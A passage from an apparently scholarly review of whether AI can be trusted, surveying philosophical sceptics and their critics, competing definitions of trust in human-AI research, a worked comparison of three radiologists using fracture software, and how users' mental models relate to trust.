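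Hatherley supports premise 1 with two cases. A burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his break-in around her routine. A man in chronic pain goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she will help. Both men depend on another person's behaviour, but only the patient trusts that person.

Ryan divides trust into five components. AI can meet three of them, because people can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. It fails the other two, which are motivation and the possibility of betrayal. Ryan borrows an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering the robot chauffeur of a self-driving car to drive through a red light because he needs to get his wife to hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani would feel let down, but he concedes that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's programming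 left it no alternative.

For premise 3, Ryan argues that programmers can give a system something that works like a motive, but that nothing matters to the system and it cannot be moved by someone counting on it. Hatherley adds that if a diagnostic system makes a fatal error, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise.

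A dog seems to have motives, often including affection for its handler, but it isn't morally answerable. People who think a handler can trust her dog should therefore doubt that trust requires answerability. Ryan lists a dog that tears up the sofa, along with a broken lift and a computer that won't start, as things that can disappoint but not betray. Wood, however, starts from working dogs in thinking about trust in autonomous systems. He proposes that people who use such systems in medicine or war should see themselves as *handlers*, who work with the system and remain responsible for what it does. The comparison with dogs gives less support to the idea that people can trust software, which isn't answerable and, if premise 3 is right, has no affection either.

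Whether premise 3 is true also depends on the machine. Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and called general AI speculative. Current chatbots handle a wide range of tasks and give reasons for what they do, so the premise needs a separate defence for them. A chatbot's statement that it cares about a user is weak evidence that it does, because it could have learned to say so from text written by people who care about each other. The argument leaves open whether some future system could have motives and be answerable.

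Ryan sometimes makes the stronger claim that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted. The weaker conclusion in step 4 is easier to defend. A user who believes that a chatbot loves her has the expectation described in premise 1, so she does trust it, even if her belief is wrong and her trust is misplaced.

Some sceptics also argue that trust in AI would be undesirable even if it were possible. Joanna Bryson warns that companies could escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. Ryan gives the example of a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the car made its own decision. This risk is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it does not show that passengers are misusing the word "trust", because a court can hold a carmaker liable whether or not the passengers trusted the car.

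### Replies to the sceptics

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys several replies. In one, Georg Starke and colleagues reject premise 3 and argue that AI has a minimal kind of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which a person can take out of the lock only by locking the door. The key helps to enforce a rule, so in a weak sense it acts. Melvin Chen also attributes some form of agency or intention to AI, as do Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh. Durán and Pozzi ask whether such minimal agency can support the expectations that come with trust. The example of the key suggests that it cannot, since a tenant who gets locked out has no grievance against the key.

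Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp instead reject the demand for human-like motives in premises 1 and 2. As Donati explains, they hold that a thing is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. Fracture software, for example, ought to find fractures because that is what it is for. Donati objects that the account risks including relationships with no moral side. A thermostat also has a function, but it is hard to see how it wrongs anybody when it fails.

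C. Thi Nguyen denies that premise 1 describes all trust. He describes another form, the *unquestioning attitude*, in which a person relies on something and stops asking whether it is reliable. People can have this attitude to objects. A climber who trusts her rope climbs without wondering whether it will hold. For Nguyen, this is how people make outside things work almost like parts of themselves, and it explains why someone might feel betrayed by a phone much as they might by their own memory.

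A sceptic can accept that people have the attitude Nguyen describes and still deny that a rope betrays a climber when it fails. Her shock may resemble the feeling of betrayal, but nobody has betrayed her unless a manufacturer or a friend was careless. Durán and Pozzi raise a related objection to an account of trust as reliance without monitoring. They argue that people often rely on things without checking them. If that is ordinary reliance, then what Nguyen calls trust is only one kind of reliance.

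Even so, Nguyen's view is a problem for step 5, which says that only reliance is left once the expectation of goodwill has gone. One doctor might examine every red box for herself, while another has stopped wondering whether the boxes are right. Neither expects goodwill from the software, but their attitudes differ in a way that affects patients. The second doctor's attitude therefore needs a name, whether or not "trust" is the best one.

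Mariarosaria Taddeo's concept of *e-trust* also departs from premise 1. She developed it for artificial agents that interact in a digital system. A program choosing which of several others to get information from can judge their trustworthiness by how often they have succeeded before. Trust lets the program reach its goal with less effort, because it delegates the task without supervising it. This definition is workable for software, which cannot feel betrayed. When the trustor is a person, however, a sceptic can answer that a success rate supports a prediction, and that the burglar also had a good record on which to base a prediction.

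Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes a related objection to Hatherley's claim that AI falls outside every familiar philosophical account of trust. Mainz argues that at least one account of trust between agents allows for trust in AI. This weakens Hatherley's generalization, but it doesn't settle which account is right.

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) accept the sceptics' premise 1 for trust in people but not for trust in AI. They treat the two as distinct notions that share a core: both rest on reliability, have an ethical side, and matter where someone is vulnerable. On this view, the term "reliable AI" leaves out too much. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this with a neural network that predicts from facial features who is a criminal. Even if its predictions were highly accurate, a judge who sentenced people on the basis of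 their facial features would violate their rights.

Sceptics can agree that accuracy isn't enough. They can require a system to be fair as well as reliable, and hold its makers and the judge to account, without saying that anyone trusts the system. Their disagreement with Zanotti and colleagues therefore seems largely about which word to use. The choice still matters, because "trustworthy" may suggest to users that a system means well.

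### Trust in the people behind the system

Margit Sutrop accepts the sceptics' argument and concludes that people who seem to trust AI really trust or distrust those who develop, deploy and use it. Ryan does not object to this kind of trust. He discusses eBay, whose users rely on its algorithms but can trust the company to deal with fraud. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that trust can be spread over a network of people and artificial agents. Ryan replies that trusting the network does not imply trusting each of its parts. A passenger can trust an airline without trusting every member of its staff.

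On Philip Nickel's account, a doctor gives an AI system *discretionary authority*, which means that she lets it answer certain questions for her. She expects it to work as it should, but its developers have the duty to make sure that it does, and she trusts them through the system. Durán and Pozzi object that this makes it unclear where her trust lies, and that she may in fact be trusting the developers rather than the system.

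They also object to both Sutrop and Nickel that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. This objection seems less damaging, because customers can trust a carmaker to test its cars and to recall them when something goes wrong, even though it cannot foresee every fault.

A bigger problem is that trust in makers does not explain everything a user thinks about a system. The doctor may never have heard of the company that wrote the fracture software. If the software misses several broken ribs, she will probably become warier of using it for ribs, while her view of the company and the hospital stays the same. Her trust in institutions may explain why she was willing to use the software and whom she would blame if it failed, but her expectation about how it will do on the next rib is about the software itself.

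### Treating computers as social actors

People often respond to machines as if they were people, whatever philosophers conclude about trust. In experiments in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues asked participants to work with a computer and then rate it. Those who rated it on the same computer were more positive than those who used a different computer or pen and paper, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Yet participants denied that they would be polite to a computer. Findings like this led to the slogan "computers are social actors".

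*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews later evidence of the same kind. People see personalities in computers, and in virtual reality they adjust their moral judgements to fit those of a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans. In one recent study, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five.

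This counts against Hatherley's comparison with the sunrise, since people evidently don't talk about AI as they talk about the sky. But the moon and the number five are not tools. Zanotti and colleagues note that people also say they trust their bathroom scales, and that everyday language uses "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably. Comparing AI with scales would therefore be more informative than comparing it with the moon.

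The politeness experiments are also weak evidence of trust in Baier's sense. Someone can be polite to a computer out of habit without believing it has feelings, and the participants' denials suggest that this is what happened. Likewise, a user who follows a chatbot's advice because the chatbot sounds friendly may have no view about whether it has goodwill.

Reports of betrayal are more relevant because several theories connect betrayal with trust. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. A user who felt betrayed may have been trusting somebody, which would fit Holton's account, but she could have been trusting either the model or the company that took it away.

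Feeling betrayed is apt only if someone had an obligation to the person and failed to meet it, so having the feeling does not show that it is apt. Similarly, a person can feel real terror of a harmless spider. A user who paid for a service and lost a valued part of it without warning may have a fair complaint against the company, but she would have one against the model only if it could owe her something, which is the point in dispute. Grief may be apt either way, since people can grieve for things that never owed them anything.

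Everett and colleagues make the same distinction between the philosophical and psychological questions. Even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, experiments can test whether people treat it as if it could, though the results would not show that people are right to do so.

### What changes for experiments if the sceptics are right

Researchers usually want users' perceptions to match the system. If the sceptics are right, a chatbot has no motives and therefore no goodwill. Users who rate it as highly benevolent on a questionnaire would then be mistaken, unless they were thinking of the company or meant only that the chatbot is useful. A design change that raised these ratings by making the chatbot seem to care would make users' beliefs less accurate.

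Experiments that put a machine in a role designed for a person would also need to be reconsidered. In the *trust game*, one player sends money to a second player, who decides how much to return. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. Some researchers have given the second role to an AI system, but Everett and colleagues point out that the system is unlikely to value money as people do. When both players are people, the sender counts on the second player to resist the temptation to keep the money. Without that temptation, the amount sent may reflect a guess about how the system works.

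Findings about interpersonal trust that depend on how the trusted person responds to being trusted may not carry over to AI either. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car despite their doubts, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible, but a doctor can't make fracture-detection software more careful by showing faith in it.

Much of the research would still hold if AI could only be relied on. Doctors who accept wrong red boxes harm patients whether or not anyone calls their attitude trust, and researchers can count those errors without a theory of goodwill. Lee and See's definition would also still describe an attitude people have, because it doesn't refer to motives or blame. A sceptic could accept the results of a study that used this definition and object only to the word "trust".

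Ryan recommends "reliable AI" in place of "trustworthy AI", which works reasonably well for describing a system. "Trust" is harder to replace when describing the user, because philosophers and experimenters use "reliance" differently. In philosophy, reliance often includes an expectation that something will perform, whereas in experiments it usually means behaviour. If researchers replaced "trust" with "reliance" throughout, they would lose the distinction between expecting the software to be right and merely following it.

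## Definitions of trust in AI compared

Researchers who keep the word "trust" need to define it, but as of early 2021 most had not. Vereschak and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, an archive of computing research, for experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. They narrowed about 5,000 results to 83 papers. Only 22 of these (26.5 per cent) defined trust, and they used eleven definitions between them. Lee and See's was the most common, appearing in ten papers.

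Vereschak and colleagues checked whether each definition treats trust as an attitude, includes a positive expectation of the trustee, and mentions the trustor's vulnerability. All eleven treat trust as an attitude and eight include a positive expectation, but only three mention vulnerability.

The agreement that trust is an attitude is looser than it sounds. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* gives the wording of all eleven definitions, and only Lee and See's contains the word "attitude". Others call trust a willingness, a psychological state, a relationship between two entities, or a hidden variable that summarises past experience with a robot. One comes close to treating trust as behaviour, since it includes the likelihood of following a robot's decisions. There may be slightly fewer than eleven distinct definitions, because the supplement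 attributes almost the same sentence to two sources.

### Trust without vulnerability

Vereschak and colleagues use the example of a seriously ill patient to explain why vulnerability matters to trust. Her doctor proposes a treatment that has a 30 per cent chance of curing her and may have severe side effects. To accept, she has to decide that the doctor's judgement is good enough to risk her health on. If her illness were mild and the treatment harmless, she could take the advice without making that decision, and Vereschak and colleagues would call her attitude to the doctor confidence rather than trust.

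Her opinion of the doctor might be the same in both cases, but she might look for alternatives to the dangerous treatment or refuse it. A researcher who measures her opinion only in the harmless case therefore can't tell whether she would accept a possible loss, and this acceptance separates trust from confidence. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model, in which people can cooperate without trust if they have nothing to lose.

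Vereschak and colleagues count Madsen and Gregor's definition of trust, adapted from McAllister, among those that describe confidence. It defines trust as how far a user is confident in an AI system's recommendations and willing to act on them. The classification seems a little harsh, because someone who is willing to act on a recommendation about surgery is willing to bear the consequences, even if the definition doesn't mention them. The opposite problem may be more serious, where a paper quotes Lee and See on vulnerability but reports an experiment in which participants have nothing to lose.

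In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues examined seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for methods that explain the output of language models. They asked whether each task would take a person real effort, and whether a wrong answer would have any undesirable consequence. Judging whether one short sentence follows from another fails both tests. Only two or three datasets passed, including one that involves reading reports of clinical trials to find out whether a treatment worked. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

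### Counts since 2021

*Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, published before December 2023, that measured trust in AI with a multi-item questionnaire. Thirteen (29 per cent) did not clearly define trust, compared with nearly three-quarters of the papers in the 2021 review.

This doesn't show that the field has improved, because Aquilino and colleagues included only journal articles, whereas 79 of the 83 papers in the earlier review came from conference proceedings. Definitions were much rarer in software engineering over roughly the same years. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) found 58 papers from 2022 to 2024 in leading venues that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, of which three defined it.

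Researchers who define trust don't always use the same definition. In research on robots, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that ten articles gave no definition and about as many created their own. Six used Lee and See's definition, and two used Mayer and colleagues'.

Some of the newer definitions also blur distinctions that the older ones kept. Aquilino and colleagues report a study that defined trust as the degree to which people consider AI trustworthy, which is the same as perceived trustworthiness. Another study defined it as the belief in an algorithm and the intention to keep using it. If researchers use this second definition and find that trust predicts use, the finding is partly circular, because the definition already includes the intention to use the algorithm.

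Some software engineers treat trust as behaviour, measuring programmers' trust in an AI assistant by the share of its code suggestions they accept. Baltes and colleagues object that a programmer may accept a suggestion because she is short of time, and that many developers use these assistants while distrusting their accuracy.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues define trust specifically for AI. A person trusts a model, in their sense, if she perceives it as trustworthy to a *contract* and accepts vulnerability to what it does. A contract is an explicit or implicit commitment about the system's behaviour that someone might count on. Software that detects fractures might have one contract to find breaks in wrists, another to work equally well for patients of every race, and another to keep their images private. The software is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract.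 The idea draws on Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment, but Jacovi and colleagues place the obligation on the developer.

Jacovi and colleagues insist that researchers state the contract, because the same system can fulfil one contract and break another. Suppose software that checks X-rays for broken bones is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that it is nearly always right about adults and nearly always wrong about children. A doctor who knows this can use it for adults. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but she can now anticipate when it will be correct, and Jacovi and colleagues consider anticipating behaviour to be the purpose of trust.

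Trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A company with a large budget might build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. Doctors who trust the product because of its interface would be right about its quality, but their trust would be unwarranted because they would still trust it if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues note that other researchers call warranted trust "calibrated", but the doctors' trust may match the software's quality by luck, which would make it calibrated without being warranted.

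Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause. *Intrinsic* causes lie in how the system reaches its output. The user has to understand the system's actual reasoning, and it has to fit her ideas about how the task should be done. A radiologist might gain intrinsic trust on learning that the software responds to a break in the bone's outline and ignores the labels on the image. Someone who can't read an X-ray could not gain trust this way, however simple the explanation, because she would have nothing to compare the software's reasoning with.

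Trust has an *extrinsic* cause when it comes from the system's observed behaviour. Users may learn about this behaviour from an expert's opinion, results from everyday use, or a test on images with known diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is only as well founded as the evaluation behind it. For example, a test on adults' wrists gives a doctor little reason to trust the software with children's wrists.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to find out whether trust is warranted:

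1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for instance by making its predictions worse or replacing it with a version that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when researchers change an AI's performance, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose radiologists working on archived images rate their trust in fracture-detection software at 6 out of 7 on average, and researchers then make the software miss half the fractures. If the average rating falls to 3, much of the original trust was due to the software's performance. If it stays at 6, the trust was due to something else, perhaps the interface.

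A rating may also stay unchanged because the participant has not noticed that the software got worse. A radiologist may trust the software because of a careful published trial. Her trust is warranted, since worse software would have done worse in the trial and she would have trusted it less. But if researchers then secretly damage the software, her trust may stay the same until she notices its mistakes. The test therefore needs to give participants enough feedback to detect the change, or it will count some warranted trust as unwarranted.

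Ferrario and Loi (2022) raise a more basic objection in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They argue that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. Suppose the software's detection rate falls from 95 to 70 per cent, and a doctor's estimate of it falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Her trust passes the test because it responded to the change, but her estimate was 5 points too high before and is 20 points too high now.

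Jacovi and colleagues accept that general trust rises and falls, but hold that trust in a single contract can be simply warranted or unwarranted. One could therefore reply by writing a level of accuracy into the contract, for instance that the software will find at least nine in ten wrist fractures. The doctor's belief that it still does so would then be false. This works if researchers can agree on a threshold, but a doctor deciding how carefully to check an image needs an estimate of the error rate, and the definition gives no standard for judging that estimate.

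### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Other philosophers look for trust in what the trustor stops doing. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, distinguish three forms of it:

- *Simple trust* is willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering further information about whether it is reliable.
- *Reflective trust* is the belief that the trustee is trustworthy.
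- *Paradigmatic trust* combines the two.

A doctor who acts on the software's red box without checking it has simple trust. If she also believes, on reflection, that the software performs its task well, she has paradigmatic trust. In their later paper, Ferrario and Loi add that this belief should be justified and should be what causes her to monitor the software less.

Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers who connect trust with not monitoring often argue that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but not betrayed. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, define trust "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the trustee. The two positions are closer than they seem, because both allow that a doctor can trust software she could check but chooses not to. They disagree about whether a doctor who does check the software can still trust it.

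Ferrario and Loi's account has the odd consequence that a patient may trust her doctor and the software as a pair precisely because the doctor doesn't trust the software completely and catches its mistakes. On this view, an explanation of the software's output can increase the patient's trust in the pair by helping the doctor monitor the software, without increasing the doctor's own trust in it.

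People often check things they trust, which is the main difficulty for the account that trust requires an absence of monitoring. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The users described the app as trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they checked its identifications and accepted them selectively. Kim and colleagues conclude that a general attitude of trust is distinct from the decision to accept a particular output. If the account were right, these users would be wrong to say they trusted the app.

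Ferrario and Loi can reply that monitoring comes in degrees. A birdwatcher who glances at a field guide monitors the app less than one who identifies the bird from scratch, so she trusts it more. Ferrario later extended this idea in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, where trust measures how efficiently someone relies on a system, given the effort spent on monitoring, and any reliance involves some trust. This accounts for the birdwatchers, but it has the serious drawback that someone who follows a system against her better judgement would also seem to trust it a little.

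Zanotti and colleagues would also object that reliability alone doesn't make AI trustworthy. This objection probably wouldn't persuade Ferrario and Loi, because they provisionally treat reliability and trustworthiness as the same thing.

### Trust as delegation

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed their theory of trust in the late 1990s for software agents that must decide which other agents should do a task. In their theory, trust is based on the trustor's beliefs. She has a goal and believes that the trustee is competent and willing to achieve it. She also believes that she needs the trustee's help, or is at least better off with it. If these beliefs are strong enough, she delegates the task, which means that she makes the trustee's action part of her own plan.

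Ferrario and colleagues quote the pair's idea that trust depends on a "threshold value" of certainty. A doctor might let software read an image of a toe if she is 80 per cent sure it will be right, but want to be 99 per cent sure for a child's elbow. The theory thus explains how she can use the software for only some patients without changing her opinion of it.

According to Castelfranchi and Falcone, the trustor needs to believe that the trustee will actually do the task. When the trustee has intentions, this is a belief about its willingness. Software has no will, so for fracture software it would be enough to believe that the program will run and analyse the image.

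Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory is harder to apply to people who trust without weighing anything up, such as someone who follows a familiar tool because it feels safe, without any particular belief about its competence. Castelfranchi and Falcone later allowed for intuitive and emotional forms of trust. One could also credit this person with an unspoken belief, since she would be surprised if the tool failed. But if surprise alone shows a belief, the theory does little to explain how deliberate trust differs from habit. Ferrario and colleagues' concept of simple trust describes such a person more directly.

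### Cues of trustworthiness

Users can rarely observe how trustworthy a system is, so they have to judge it from signs. In 2022, Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar drew on communication research to build a model around these signs, which they call *trustworthiness cues*. A fracture tool might display a confidence score, an explanation, a regulator's approval or the logo of a famous hospital. Some users examine a cue carefully, while others apply a rule of thumb, such as assuming that any result with a percentage is precise.

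The model explains how two doctors can look at the same screen and reach different judgements. It also explains how a company can gain trust that its product doesn't deserve, since printing "99% accurate" on a screen is easy. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend cues that reflect the system's real qualities, and cues that are *expensive*, meaning difficult for an untrustworthy system to produce. For example, such a system would find it harder to get a good result in an independent trial than to display a slogan.

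Liao and Sundar's model is incomplete as a definition of trust. It describes how people arrive at a judgement, but not whether that judgement amounts to trust or only to a good opinion of the system. Kim and colleagues preferred Mayer and colleagues' model for a similar reason, since they wanted to follow users from their perceptions to their decisions. But Liao and Sundar were asking how systems communicate trustworthiness, and the definitions of trust need an answer to that question. Jacovi and colleagues require trustworthiness to cause trust, and it usually does so through cues.

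### Three radiologists, one tool

The definitions often agree about ordinary cases, so it helps to apply them to cases where they disagree. Suppose three radiologists use the same AI tool to detect fractures, and each would be responsible for a missed fracture. Holm believes the tool is accurate but rereads every image from scratch before signing her report. Lind also believes it is accurate and follows it without checking. Rask doubts the tool and follows it only because the hospital's rules require her to.

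| What trust is | Holm (believes, rechecks) | Lind (believes, follows) | Rask (doubts, obeys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attitude that the tool will help, where there is something to lose (Lee and See) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer and colleagues) | Only if she would be willing to skip the recheck | Yes | No |
| Acceptance of the tool's output | Yes, when her own reading agrees | Yes | Yes |
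| Perceiving the tool as trustworthy to a contract and accepting vulnerability | No, if her recheck would catch its errors | Yes | No |
| Willingness to rely without monitoring (simple trust) | No | Yes | No |
| Belief that the tool is trustworthy (reflective trust) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delegation based on beliefs (Castelfranchi and Falcone) | No, she has the beliefs but keeps the task | Yes | No, she hands over the task without the beliefs |

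Every definition counts Lind as trusting. A definition based on belief also includes Holm, who has the belief but does not depend on the tool, and leaves out Rask, who depends on it without the belief. One based on accepting output always includes Rask, but includes Holm only when she agrees with the tool. Definitions that require both belief and dependence leave out both women. In the contract account, Jacovi and colleagues also reserve "trust" for systems to which people attribute intentions. If Lind sees the tool as a mere instrument, they would say that he relies on it rather than trusts it.

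The definitions disagree about whether Holm trusts the tool partly because they treat vulnerability differently. For Lee and See, vulnerability comes from the situation. A patient's wrist is at stake whatever Holm does, so her favourable attitude counts as trust. For Jacovi and colleagues, she has to accept vulnerability to the tool itself, which her recheck is meant to prevent. The recheck may not always succeed. If a red box changes her mind about a faint line she would otherwise have ignored, she depends on the tool for that patient and, on their account, trusts it in that case.

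Her reasons for rechecking also matter. If the hospital requires two independent readings, her second look isn't evidence of her attitude. If she rechecks because she expects the tool to fail occasionally in ways she could catch, she may both trust and distrust it. Visser and colleagues argue that such vigilance could prevent over-reliance better than a general loss of trust would, since a radiologist who merely trusted the tool less would also reject more of its correct readings. But they admit that researchers have rarely tested whether trust and distrust are separate.

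The definitions disagree again if Lind has used the tool for so long that he no longer has any opinion about its accuracy and follows the boxes out of habit. He still accepts its output and is willing to rely on it without monitoring, so he has simple trust. But he no longer has reflective trust, and Castelfranchi and Falcone could say he trusts the tool only by attributing to him beliefs he has never considered.

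Rask has doubts about the software, but she might still follow the rule willingly because she trusts the hospital to have chosen its software with care. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) found that some writers on the subject mean trust in the technology, some mean trust in the organisation behind it, and others mean trust in the laws and institutions that restrain both. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (Banczyk and Dibbern, 2026) reports a similar split in a review of 57 studies, some of which treat AI as a human-like trustee, some as a technology, and some as a stand-in for its provider.

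## How trust relates to users' mental models

Holm and Lind both believe their fracture tool is accurate, but they may understand it differently. Holm might know that the company trained it mainly on X-rays of adults, while Lind knows only that it has rarely been wrong in his experience. How such differences affect trust depends on whether understanding produces trust, forms part of it or makes it unnecessary.

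### What a mental model contains

A user's mental model of an AI system can include beliefs about how it works, what information it has and when it makes mistakes. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. An engineer may know how an X-ray tool's neural network turns pixels into red boxes around broken bones, but not know that the tool often misses breaks under a plaster cast. A nurse who has used the tool for a year may have noticed these misses without knowing what a neural network is.

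Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, gave an influential early account of mental models in 1983. He found that people's models of everyday devices were incomplete and unstable, and often included superstitions. Some calculator users, for example, pressed the clear key several times when one press was enough. Norman thought this was fairly sensible, because a few extra presses took less effort than remembering when they were needed. He also warned researchers not to confuse the model in a user's head with their own description of it.

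*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a good mental model as one that helps the user predict what the system will do, imagine it at work and recognise its limits. The nurse's model may do this even if she wrongly thinks that glare from white plaster interferes with the software.

### How researchers find out what users believe

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, compare about a dozen ways to elicit a mental model, which means getting a person to express it in a form that others can examine. Three of them show the main trade-offs:

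- *Thinking aloud.* Participants say what is going through their minds while they use the system. This produces rich material, but researchers have to transcribe and analyse all of it.
- *Diagrams.* Participants draw the parts of the system and how they affect one another. A diagram can be thorough, though it takes time to make.
- *Prediction tasks.* Participants see new cases and predict what the system will do. This is quick, but a correct prediction may be a lucky guess, so Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking how confident people are and why.

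Researchers can score a user's account of a system against an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, break an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six statements, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A driver who mentioned three of the six statements would score 50 per cent for completeness. But this score mostly reflects knowledge of the mechanism, and a driver who had never heard of the magnet might know better than the expert when to switch the cruise control off.

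Different methods of assessing mental models can also give different results for the same person. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated factory well despite a poor understanding of it. They therefore advise using more than one method. Asking people how well they understand a system is risky because they tend to overestimate their understanding.

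*Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) proposes using behaviour as evidence too, since the moves people make in a game against an AI may reveal beliefs they don't put into words. But the same move can follow from several different beliefs.

Researchers have not agreed on how to study users' mental models, or even on what the term "mental model" means. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers also use the term interchangeably with others, such as "folk theories".

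*Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* stretches the meaning of "mental model". Medical experts diagnosed four patients who might have had COVID-19, first alone and then with a classifier that gave its rules. They rated how satisfied they were with various aspects of the rules, and stated how strongly each kind of satisfaction affected the others and their trust. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a network and used it to calculate a trust score between −1 and 1. They call this network a mental model, but it describes how the expert thinks her satisfaction leads to trust, not whether she knows when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

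### Four accounts of trust and understanding

In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, trust results from the user's mental model. The user has several ideas of what the system might be like and thinks some of them likelier than others. Her trust depends on how likely she thinks the system is to do what she wants, averaged over these possibilities:

P(success) = sum over all models M of P(success if M is true) × P(M is true)

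Suppose a user is about to watch a robot lift a heavy block. She thinks the robot is equally likely to be strong, in which case it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, or weak, in which case it would succeed 10 per cent. She therefore expects success with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent. If she becomes certain that the robot is strong, her expectation rises to 90 per cent and her trust rises with it. Her trust is appropriate if her expectation equals the robot's real chance of success.

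The researchers tested the framework on 123 people, who imagined that they were advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Participants read about a task, filled in a fifteen-item trust questionnaire, watched a video of the robot and filled in the questionnaire again. Each participant saw good or bad news about one aspect of the robot:

- *Performance.* The robot lifted a heavy block onto another block, or tried and failed.
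- *Process.* The robot had to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. It either took the block within reach or first moved some red blocks to get at one underneath.
- *Purpose.* The robot helped the participant's friend win a block-stacking competition, or it helped the friend's rival.

Good news raised trust in all three scenarios. Bad news clearly lowered it only when the robot failed to lift the block. Trust fell slightly when the robot helped the rival, but the change was not statistically significant. Trust rose when the robot took the roundabout route to the purple block.

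The researchers explain the rise by pointing out that participants who watched the robot do the job clumsily still learned that it could do it. This explanation is plausible, and ratings of the robot's performance did rise most. But it also makes the framework hard to refute, because the researchers didn't ask participants separately what they believed about the robot and so could attribute almost any change in trust to some change in belief.

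The small effect of helping the rival may be due to the questionnaire. Its items about purpose measure people's faith that the robot will complete its task, and a robot that stacks the rival's blocks has still shown that it can stack blocks. The groups were also small, at 18 to 22 people each, so a modest fall in trust could have gone undetected.

The same questionnaire includes the statement "I understand why the robot completed the task in that manner". Anyone who agrees with it gets a higher trust score, so understanding counts as part of trust as well as a cause of it. Madsen and Gregor's scale explicitly includes understanding as a component of trust. Five of its 25 items, listed in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"*, measure *perceived understandability*, for example by asking whether it is easy to follow what the system does. Another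 five measure *faith*, including "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself".

Combining these items into one score can hide important changes. Suppose a doctor answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and a training course raises each of her answers on understandability by three points. If nothing else changes, her average trust score rises by 0.6 (15 points spread over 25 items). But if the course also teaches her not to believe the software blindly, and each of her answers on faith falls by three points, her average stays the same. She now understands the software better and defers to it less, but the average shows neither change.

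Other researchers treat trust as a summary of past experience. Vereschak and colleagues collected one such definition, which adds "mental model" in brackets, as though trust and a mental model were the same thing. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes a user's mental model as a record of which cases she trusts the system to get right, which she builds up from feedback. This works well for a user who has seen a system succeed and fail many times, but less well for a new user, who may already trust the system because of its reputation or an advertisement.

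In 1968, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of coping with complexity. Other people could do far more things tomorrow than anyone can plan for. Someone who trusts them acts as if many of those possibilities won't happen, so she can get on with her life. She usually has some evidence for her trust, but her trust goes beyond it. Similarly, a doctor who trusts the fracture software doesn't consider every way it might misread an image, and her trust substitutes for understanding she lacks.

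### What should happen when understanding improves

These accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose a doctor takes a course on the fracture software, with lectures but no practice cases, and understands the software better afterward. She may learn that it is better than she thought, or worse.

| How trust relates to understanding | The software is better than she thought | The software is worse than she thought |
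|---|---|---|
| Trust results from the mental model | Trust rises | Trust falls |
| Understanding is part of trust | Trust rises | Trust may rise, fall or stay the same, because better understanding offsets lower expectations |
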